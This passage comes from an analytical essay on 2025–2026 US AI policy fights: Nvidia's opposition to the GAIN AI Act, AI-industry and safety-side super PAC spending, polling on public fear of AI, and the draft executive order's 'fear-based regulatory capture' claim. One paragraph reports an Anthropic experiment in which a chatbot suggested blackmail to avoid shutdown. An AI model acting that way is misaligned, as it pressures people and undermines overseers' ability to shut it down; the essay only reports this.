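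By September Nvidia was fighting the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted to add to the annual defence bill. The act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition and solve "a problem that does not exist". It added that the diffusion rule had been "based on doomer science fiction, and should not be revived".

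Nvidia blamed the earlier diffusion rule on doomers, and then called the bill "just another variation" of that rule in a statement to Tom's Hardware, quoted in *Nvidia says we never deprive American customers* (2025). Nvidia was more polite in that statement, saying the bill "may have good intentions". The New York Times reported on 9 September, in *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, that the company was portraying Republican proposals as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers".

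Sacks had called supporters of chip controls doomers in May and June, before Nvidia did. But he was attacking a Biden administration rule that Trump was dropping, while Nvidia used the word against a pending Republican bill, which shocked some Republicans.

The "doomer" label did not fit the GAIN AI Act well. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment", and Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, included it in his own package of changes to the defence bill. Nvidia could point out that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Palladium lists among the doomers' organisations, supported the act. But the group's president, Brad Carson, made the case jointly with Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank. Carson and Cass (2025) complained in *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that American firms,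 universities and start-ups could end up "at the back of the line" for chips. That would be an odd concern for people who wanted American AI to slow down. Sacks would presumably call it another disguise, but he would still need to answer the argument.

Carson said that chips were in short supply, so every advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that the bill would limit the company's ability to sell AI chips to China, a trade that The New York Times estimated could be worth as much as $50 billion over the next year. A rule that gives Americans priority can block many exports only if American customers are waiting for chips, so Nvidia's order books could have settled much of the dispute. Nvidia's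 best reply would be that somebody is always waiting for a popular chip, so an ordinary delivery delay in Ohio could hold up an export. That is a reasonable objection, but it concerns how the bill was drafted and is unrelated to doomers.

Sacks took Nvidia's side. By late September he was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary. The administration feared the measure would undermine its plan to sell American technology abroad and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Other White House officials were lobbying against it in November, and negotiators left it out of the final defence bill in December. The White House's opposition explains Nvidia's win at least as well as the insult does.

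Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also wanted Washington to stop states from making their own AI rules, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Congress left that measure out of the defence bill too.

### Leading the Future

In late August 2025, several investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the PAC's backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

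The $100 million in that headline included pledges. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to election filings described in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz, partners in the same firm, had given $12.5 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given a combined $25 million. Together, these donations made up 98 per cent of the total.

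Fox News reported a much larger figure for 2025, over $125 million, which probably includes pledges. Andreessen and Horowitz had given another $25 million by April 2026, and the group expected the same amount from the Brockmans. The group's non-profit arm, Build American AI, has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws.

Leading the Future chose its labels more carefully than Sacks did. At its launch it promised to oppose policies that would hold back innovation or help China get ahead. On its website, it refers to "a positive, forward-looking agenda". In February 2026 its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned against surrendering the country's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Hunt's accusation was much the same as Sacks's, that a few zealots wanted to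 control AI, but voters could understand it without having heard of effective altruism.

The group's advertisements avoided the subject almost entirely. They were to cover issues such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant leaving out AI, because this approach had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. The group had plenty of money to use "doomer" in television advertisements if its strategists had thought the word would win votes. They seem to have judged that the argument about doomers mattered to officials and investors but hardly at all to voters.

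Their biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's AI law and was running for Congress as a Democrat. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June 2026.

The victory brought other problems. OpenAI employees had criticised Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, and OpenAI published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had said in February that their second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. Brockman never announced the change, which became public only when The New York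 Times reported it on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Conway said in October that he would not give again either.

By then the AI groups had largely retreated. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, against 10 of 17 for Public First. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a new super PAC linked to the group also spent millions on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

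### Which side spent more

Sacks said a rich donor network funded doomerism, while his critics say a far richer industry paid to stop regulation. Nobody can fairly compare the two sides' spending for 2025. Leading the Future was raising money for elections, but Public First started months later. Effective altruist donors had spent heavily on AI risk over many years, but much of that money paid for research and salaries rather than campaign advertisements.

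The 2026 midterms allow a better comparison, which does not fit either account very well. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. On that measure, the supporters of regulation spent slightly more. But Public First supplied its own figure, and the comparison depends on which side Anthropic is assigned to.

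Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's non-profit arm had raised by late September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. If that restriction covered all of Anthropic's money, about $40 million was available for campaigning, less than the $63 million Public First says it spent. The public figures are hard to reconcile, though the group may have raised more in October or counted several organisations together.

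Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic in the industry and counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. On that definition, the industry gave more than four times the roughly $40 million that Public First had from everybody else. Counting Anthropic's $40 million on the safety side instead makes the totals $140 million and $80 million, a ratio of less than two to one. These sums are rough because the two original totals come from different organisations, but reclassifying Anthropic cuts the ratio by more than half.

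| Measure | Against strict rules | For stricter rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised for elections in 2025 | $50.8 million (Leading the Future) | Public First began months later | Different periods |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | Public First supplied its own figure |
| Raised by late September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million | Half of the second figure came from Anthropic |
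| Federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025 | 3,570 for all clients | Included in the same count | A headcount of both sides |

Lobbying is even harder to compare. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2020. Most of them presumably had business clients, but the count includes everyone who did any work on AI and does not show how much they were paid.

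Whether to count personal donations is another problem. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Brockman said his political spending was about AI, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. That would be a reason to count the donation, but the super PAC could spend the money on anything, and no safety group has an obvious equivalent.

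### What a motive can show

Andreessen argues that safety researchers' worry shouldn't be taken at face value because donors pay them to be worried. Critics reply that the same argument applies to investors' reassurances, because investors profit when governments leave AI companies alone. Anyone who accepts one argument has to accept the other or explain why the cases differ.

The financial incentives of investors and grant-funded researchers differ somewhat. An investor can make billions if AI companies grow, while a researcher on a grant gets a salary. Dustin Moskovitz gives his money away, though he was also an early investor in Anthropic. But a researcher whose whole field depends on one funder might find it harder to change his mind than an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies.

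On 30 November 2025, The New York Times reported that Sacks had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. The figure of 449 probably overstates the conflict of interest, because nearly every software company now advertises some use of AI. His public filings did not give the remaining value of the stakes, so readers could not tell how much he stood to gain. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House had granted Sacks ethics waivers, which are allowed when the government judges the interest too small to influence the official. Sacks denied any conflict, and his spokeswoman said that serving in the government had cost him money.

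A motive matters most when people have to take someone's word for something. If you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness with nothing to gain would make it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false, then hearing him make it should leave you 90 per cent confident. Suppose the witness would instead profit from being believed, and would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false. Your confidence should then rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

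Testimony from someone with a stake in a claim may be almost no evidence for it, but the stake is not a reason to believe the opposite. If every safety researcher were saying what a donor wanted to hear, their warnings would not be evidence of danger, and the danger would be as likely as it was before they spoke. The same applies to an investor who says the danger is small.

Much of this dispute rests on testimony. Only Andreessen and the people he met know what Biden's officials told him in private. Nvidia knows how long its American customers wait for chips, and a safety researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction mostly reflects his own judgement. It is sensible to ask who pays these people and to look for confirmation from someone else.

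Other people can check an argument, so Sacks's shares in AI companies could not make his August 2025 reasoning about a rapid take-off invalid. Knowing someone's motive can at most help readers decide where to look for mistakes. People with an interest often leave out whatever does not help them, so it is worth asking an investor about the harms he left out and a safety group about the costs.

As an official, Sacks made arguments and also helped choose between policies, often with information that the public did not have. Voters could reasonably want him to sell his AI holdings even if they found all his posts convincing.

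Statements against a person's financial interest deserve more weight than usual. Sacks had little to gain as an investor from saying he thought all the time about losing control of a superintelligence. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a super PAC opposed to Leading the Future, although many OpenAI employees own shares that strict regulation might make less valuable.

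Funding also did not reliably show what some politicians believed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in the congressional races, said after the election that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids", and called for federal guardrails.

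## The claim that donors manufactured public fear of AI

By the autumn of 2025, Sacks was using the labels to explain public opinion as well as to attack his opponents. Polls kept showing that Americans were uneasy about AI, and Sacks said that a few effective altruist donors had paid to make them uneasy. If that were true, politicians would have less reason to act on the unease.

Around the start of June, in his post about Barack Obama, he called this operation the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". In early November he switched to "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both names imitate "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 phrase for the armed forces and the arms makers who supplied them. They imply that people who study the dangers of AI make their living from public fear and so want more of it.

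Sacks broadened his accusation between the two posts. In the first, he attacked articles about jobs. By November, according to Roytburg, he was blaming "propaganda money" for how Americans thought about AI in general. His evidence was the survey he later cited at Davos, which found more optimism about AI in China (83 per cent) than in the United States (39 per cent).

The argument goes roughly like this:

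1. A few effective altruist donors gave more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI.
2. The money paid for a campaign of fear.
3. The campaign caused Americans' distrust of AI.
4. The distrust is therefore not organic, and lawmakers should not let it guide them.

The argument combines three claims that need to be assessed separately: that the funding exists, that it changed public opinion, and that the opinion is mistaken. Sacks did not state the third claim, but it made the argument useful to an official who wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

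### Where the $1 billion comes from

The figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher Sacks relied on, who also writes the newsletter AI Panic. In *2023*, a Techdirt article from the turn of 2024, she estimated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars since 2014 into what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from smaller funders, including FTX's Future Fund. She took the numbers from the funders' websites and public lists of donations, so others can check them. She left out grants for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

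The totals in the two summaries, half a billion dollars and $883 million, are both less than $1 billion. A post by Weiss-Blatt on X, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, explains that neither included $665 million that had gone to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Adding that sum brings the totals to about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion.

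One gift makes up 57 per cent of the smaller total and 43 per cent of the larger one. It came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who in 2021 gave the institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent it to him unasked. Weiss-Blatt wrote a separate article about what she called the "Shitcoin Donation". An organisation can spend a gift of that size over many years, so adding it to other funders' grants combines money held as savings with money being spent.

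The Techdirt article said that nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk, which cannot be true of any total that includes Buterin's gift. Musk also does not fit easily into a network that Sacks described as "Trump haters". Some money may also appear twice in the totals, because Open Philanthropy has given to other funders that then made their own grants. "More than $1 billion" is still a fair description of what donors gave over about a decade, but it is not a good estimate of spending on publicity.

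Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried as a backer. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund lasted less than a year. By September 2022 it had committed about $160 million to causes including AI and pandemic prevention. When FTX collapsed two months later, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

Recipients did get some of the FTX money. The company's bankruptcy lawyers said the Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, later agreed to repay nearly $27 million, so a list of announced grants overstates what the recipients kept. But this hardly affects Weiss-Blatt's case, because her lower total would still be about $1 billion even if the fund had promised its whole $160 million to AI groups and paid none of it.

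### Research, advocacy and Open Philanthropy's reply

Weiss-Blatt's totals combine research and advocacy. Her map covers hundreds of organisations, including university laboratories and blogs as well as groups that lobby for strict rules. Grant money that a laboratory spends on computing time does not pay for efforts to frighten the public. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited machine learning researchers to study how AI systems might come to pursue goals that nobody gave them. In early 2025 the same funder offered about $40 million for technical research in a single round.

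The spending of the non-profit Palisade Research could reasonably be counted as either research or public communication. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, founded it to study how AI can evade human control. He later decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people to explain it, and he appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders.

In its statement to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy did not dispute the sums but rejected the portrayal of it as a merchant of doom. Its spokesperson said that science and technology had greatly improved human well-being, which was why so much of its work focused on them, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks. This is a fair answer to the charge that the organisation hates technology, but Open Philanthropy did not say there how much of the money went on persuasion.

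One of its employees, lukeprog, came closer to answering that in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument was only a small part of the work. This counts against the theory of a mass campaign, but it gives some support to Sacks's other complaint, that effective altruists had influenced policy. The employee's examples of progress included controls on chip exports.

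Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also thinks its field is underfunded. It notes that philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to fight climate change in 2023 alone. Weiss-Blatt's lower total, spread over ten years, is a little under $120 million a year. A funder that wants other donors to join it has a reason to stress such comparisons. But anyone who thinks $120 million a year determined public opinion of AI would need to explain why Americans remain divided over the climate after perhaps a hundred times as much spending.

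The sums may soon be much larger. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile commentary, predicts that well over $100 billion in pledged shares will become available for philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. One per cent of that would nearly match Weiss-Blatt's lower total. By 2030, the first premise of Sacks's argument might be stronger, but the argument would still need evidence about what the money did.

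### Officials first, the public later

The donors did pay for some persuasion. Open Philanthropy supplied more than 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's funds, according to Techdirt, and the center organised the May 2023 statement on extinction. The New York Times reported the statement on its release and many opinion pieces followed, the kind of free coverage that can greatly extend the reach of a small grant.

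Donors also funded journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* identifies Open Philanthropy as the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which funds fellowships for reporters who cover AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that effective altruists and rationalists shaped the discussion of AI risk and that news coverage should reflect this. That seems right, since readers of an article about extinction would want to know if a donor with strong views on the subject had helped pay its author.

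For most of the decade, though, the donors were trying to persuade elite institutions, rather than the public, to take the risk seriously. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this effort, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The people they trained went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

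Weiss-Blatt's own research supports this. For Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she collected years of forum posts to show that the movement recruited people by promoting malaria nets and introduced them to AI risk afterwards. In one post from 2015, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Yudkowsky said that year that AI would put people off. If Weiss-Blatt is right, the movement was not fully candid with its recruits, but people who kept quiet about AI to avoid sounding strange were not campaigning to make the public afraid of it.

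Efforts to reach the public came much later. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute started a programme to fund videos and other media about AI safety, planning to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, or about 0.1 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's lower total. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million. The Frame Fellowship supported established video makers for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their output dealt with AI's effects on society.

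Some of this material was sensational. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, relying on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. "Campaign of fear" is a reasonable name for that. But most of these videos appeared after the survey that Sacks cited as evidence of the campaign's effect.

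### The survey behind the 83 and 39 per cent

Sacks attributed the two figures to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, according to Bove. The figures appeared in Stanford's annual AI Index, but came from a survey by the polling company Ipsos of about 23,700 adults in 32 countries in the spring of 2024. Ipsos asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". The 61 per cent of Americans who didn't agree include some who were unsure. Ipsos also cautions that its respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, so the 83 per cent may be too high.

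If donors caused the distrust, it should be worst where they were most active, and it should have grown with their public campaign. The same survey allows a rough test of both predictions because Ipsos had asked the question before. The AI Index dates the earlier wave to 2022, but it took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and more than a year before the open letters about extinction.

| Country | Agreed in the earlier wave (%) | Agreed in 2024 (%) | Change in points |
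|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78 | 83 | +5 |
| Germany | 37 | 47 | +10 |
| Great Britain | 38 | 46 | +8 |
| France | 31 | 41 | +10 |
| Canada | 32 | 40 | +8 |
| United States | 35 | 39 | +4 |
| Netherlands | 33 | 36 | +3 |

The gap between China and the United States was 43 points in 2021 and 44 points in 2024. Whatever caused the gap was already present in 2021, when effective altruists were still talking mostly to officials and academics.

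American optimism about AI also rose slightly during the years of the campaign. Ipsos questioned only about 1,000 Americans each time, so a change of four points could be chance, and optimism may have stayed level. Either way, optimism does not appear to have fallen, as would be expected if the campaign had been effective.

The United States is also not unusual among rich countries. The Dutch were slightly less optimistic and Canadians about the same. Britain, where effective altruism began and where the government held a summit on AI safety in 2023, was more optimistic. Sacks himself said at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI was generally "a lot lower" in Western countries, which suggests a shared cause. Indonesia and Thailand were close to China, at 80 and 77 per cent. People in fast-growing economies may expect more from new technology, though the survey cannot show that this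 is the reason.

A defender of Sacks could fairly point out that, in the table, optimism rose by an average of nine points in Germany, Britain, France and Canada but by only four in the United States. The donors' campaign might explain that five-point difference, but that is only about a ninth of the gap between the United States and China. The defender would also have to explain why optimism rose by eight points in Britain.

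Pew Research Center's polls are better evidence for Sacks. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, then rose to 52 per cent in August 2023. Each poll had more than 10,000 respondents, so sampling error doesn't explain the rise. Both open letters came out between the last two polls.

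But those were also the months when millions of people first used ChatGPT and teachers found students using it to write essays. The answers to Pew's question can't be used to separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT. The figure then barely changed, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, although the donors went on spending. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people largely stopped discussing the end of the world after 2023 and began using AI to plan children's birthday parties. If talk of extinction had been keeping concern high, concern should have fallen when that talk died down.

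Pew's surveys in other countries are harder to reconcile with the theory. Italy has never been a centre of effective altruism, yet 50 per cent of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, the same share as in the United States. In South Korea the share was only 16 per cent.

### What Americans say they are afraid of

The donors in Weiss-Blatt's count paid for work on extinction and similar catastrophes. If their money explains the public's distrust of AI, Americans should mostly fear those things. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people instead worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Weiss-Blatt had excluded most of those subjects from her total because the donors' money for existential risk was not going to them.

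Polls mostly support Adelstein, with one complication.

| Poll | US adults questioned | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | About 20,800 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited |
| YouGov, mid-2025 | More than 1,000 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
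| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 | AI putting too many people out of work permanently | 71% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 | Use of AI to stir up political chaos | 77% concerned |

More than four in ten Americans told YouGov they were concerned about human extinction from AI, far more than have ever read a paper on the subject. But it is easy to say yes when a pollster suggests a frightening possibility. Pew instead asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

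The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported this in April 2026. The finding is more credible because Seismic would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction was no higher in mid-2025 than in April 2023, and in March 2025 it had been lower, at 37 per cent. If a donor-funded campaign had manufactured public fear, concern should have risen after two more years and considerably more spending.

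Weiss-Blatt accounts for the mismatch between what donors pay for and what people fear by saying in Techdirt that AI safety organisations constantly test their messages on people of different parties, ages and levels of education. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and cites a large study by a British group. If campaigners learned that warnings about extinction do not persuade people, they could pay for videos about unemployment instead.

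A few of them have done something like this. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, posts mainly about AI and work. But the dates are still a problem for the explanation, because Amodei's warning, Obama's post and the Pew and Reuters polls all came before the fellowship, and people worried about machines taking their jobs long before anyone tested a message about AI. The theory also becomes very hard to refute if fear of extinction and fear of unemployment both count as proof that donors manipulated the public.

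### Whether the messages change minds

Experiments do show that such messages can have an effect. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain one of three kinds of headline, about catastrophic risks from AI, present harms such as bias, or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried people more throughout.

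The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on the subject, had found a similar effect in 2023. After it showed Americans and Dutch people news items about AI and extinction, more of them named AI as a possible cause.

So Sacks is right that coverage can raise fear. But both studies measured opinion soon after people read material that a researcher had given them. They provide little evidence of whether the effect lasts, or of how many Americans saw messages funded by effective altruists. To connect the $1 billion with the 39 per cent, a study would have to compare otherwise similar people who did and did not see the donors' material, and follow them for months. Neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt offered such a study.

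The smaller claim that doomer writing has affected particular people is easier to believe. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The attack is a reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully, but one person's behaviour cannot explain why half the country is worried about AI.

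Other people think the fear comes from the AI companies. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) says that the tobacco companies of the 1950s responded to evidence against cigarettes by spreading doubt, whereas AI companies fill the debate with talk of future dangers. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* cites Amodei's January 2026 essay, which described five categories of existential risk while his company kept building more powerful models.

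A chief executive's prediction gets more attention than most grants could buy, which makes this theory stronger than Sacks's in one respect. But it has the same weakness, since a company's motive for giving a warning does not show that the warning changed public opinion.

Alarm about AI can spread quickly when it comes from inside the industry, as it did in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and explained why in a post online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people then learned that leading researchers routinely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and some much higher. Donors had helped for years to make such estimates respectable, so they may be partly responsible for the alarm. But according to Axios, people were shocked because the technology's own builders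 believed the estimates.

### Whether the fears are mistaken

Even if the donors had caused all of Americans' distrust of AI, that distrust could still be justified. Charities and governments spent a great deal of money persuading people of the real dangers of smoking. Adelstein made the same point about AI when he told Roytburg that wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

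Public distrust of AI could be mistaken even if it had arisen without any of Moskovitz's money. Most people know little about how language models work, and their opinion of them may depend on a bad film or on a chatbot that helped with homework.

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other American adults, and found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. This is some evidence that the public is too pessimistic, but it is not decisive, because people who think a technology is harmful rarely choose to work on it, and many of the experts earn their living from AI.

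The answer also depends on which fear is meant. Economists can check predictions about jobs against employment figures, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way until it is too late. Timing matters too, since a person can accept that today's systems will not kill everyone and still want rules in place before much stronger ones arrive.

Sacks is right to tell lawmakers to be careful about treating polls as evidence that AI is dangerous, and they would do better to ask people who study the systems. But voters are also telling them what they want, such as jobs for their children or schools where pupils write their own essays. Nearly every interest in Washington, including the AI industry, pays to influence public opinion, and legislators do not normally ignore voters for that reason. A legislator who disregarded every change in opinion since the campaign for public attention began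 would still have the 2021 Ipsos poll to consider, in which only 35 per cent of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm.

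## The claim that state laws come from "fear-based regulatory capture"

A related argument to Sacks's account of public opinion was that anyone who had frightened Americans about AI might also have used that fear to get the laws they wanted. White House officials put this accusation in a draft executive order in November 2025 but removed it before Trump signed the order in December.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve a regulated firm or interest group instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because a government can keep out competitors in ways a company cannot. For example, a licensing board run by working hairdressers may require newcomers to complete 1,500 hours of training.

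In the fear-based version, a company or movement persuades legislators that a technology is dangerous, and they pass rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The people spreading the fear may be sincere. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws closing bars on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drink and the bootleggers because they sold it when the bars were shut. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in his 2023 essay.

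The wording in the draft order came from Sacks, who in October 2025 accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some companies and advocates exaggerated the danger of a catastrophe from AI.
2. The fear they created led states to pass AI laws.
3. Those laws cost rivals, especially start-ups, more than they cost the people who asked for them.
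4. That advantage was the purpose.
5. The laws therefore serve private interests, and the federal government should override them.

Anyone can check fairly easily whether a law burdens start-ups by reading whom it covers, but its purpose is much harder to establish. Even if the capture claim is true, a government that wants to remove the law still has to show that the public would be better off without it. A large drug company, for example, may welcome expensive safety trials because small rivals cannot afford them, but the trials may still keep dangerous drugs off the market.

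### The defence bill and the draft order

The draft appeared while Republicans in Congress were trying for a second time to block state AI laws. FedScoop reported that they planned to put a moratorium into the NDAA, the annual defence bill. On 18 November, Trump posted that he wanted a single federal standard, in that bill or another one. The White House circulated the six-page draft order, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", the next day, according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025).

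Supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans also opposed it. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill can help the measure pass, but leaders will drop it if it endangers the bill. On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill was not the best place for preemption, and negotiators left it out.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that the White House then turned to the executive order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, recalls that for a few weeks it looked as if Trump might never sign it, or might sign something much milder. But in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), he found the signed text "virtually identical" to the draft in substance.

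### What changed before Trump signed

The table compares the signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the leaked draft, posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong as *Rumored Trump EO*. The poster used ChatGPT to transcribe the draft and warned of possible mistakes, but the passages about capture and catastrophic risk match the quotations in Hendrix and Bullock.

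| Clause | Leaked draft, 19 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" | "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" |
| 1. Purpose: number of bills | States have introduced "over 1,000 AI bills" | No number; "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" |
| 1. Purpose: California | SB 53 rests on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk | No mention of California or catastrophic risk |
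| 1. Purpose: Colorado | The law may make developers "embed DEI" in models and produce false results | The law may force models to produce false results; "ideological bias" replaces "DEI" |
| 1. Purpose: who is to blame | "Sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Nobody |
| 1. Purpose: aims of a national law | A minimally burdensome standard | The same, plus protection for children, copyright and communities, and no censorship |
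| 2. Policy | A "minimally burdensome, uniform" national framework | The same without "uniform" |
| 3. Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | The same, aimed at laws inconsistent with clause 2 |
| 4. List of state laws | The Commerce Department lists laws that conflict with clause 1 | It lists "onerous" laws that conflict with clause 2, and may also list helpful ones |
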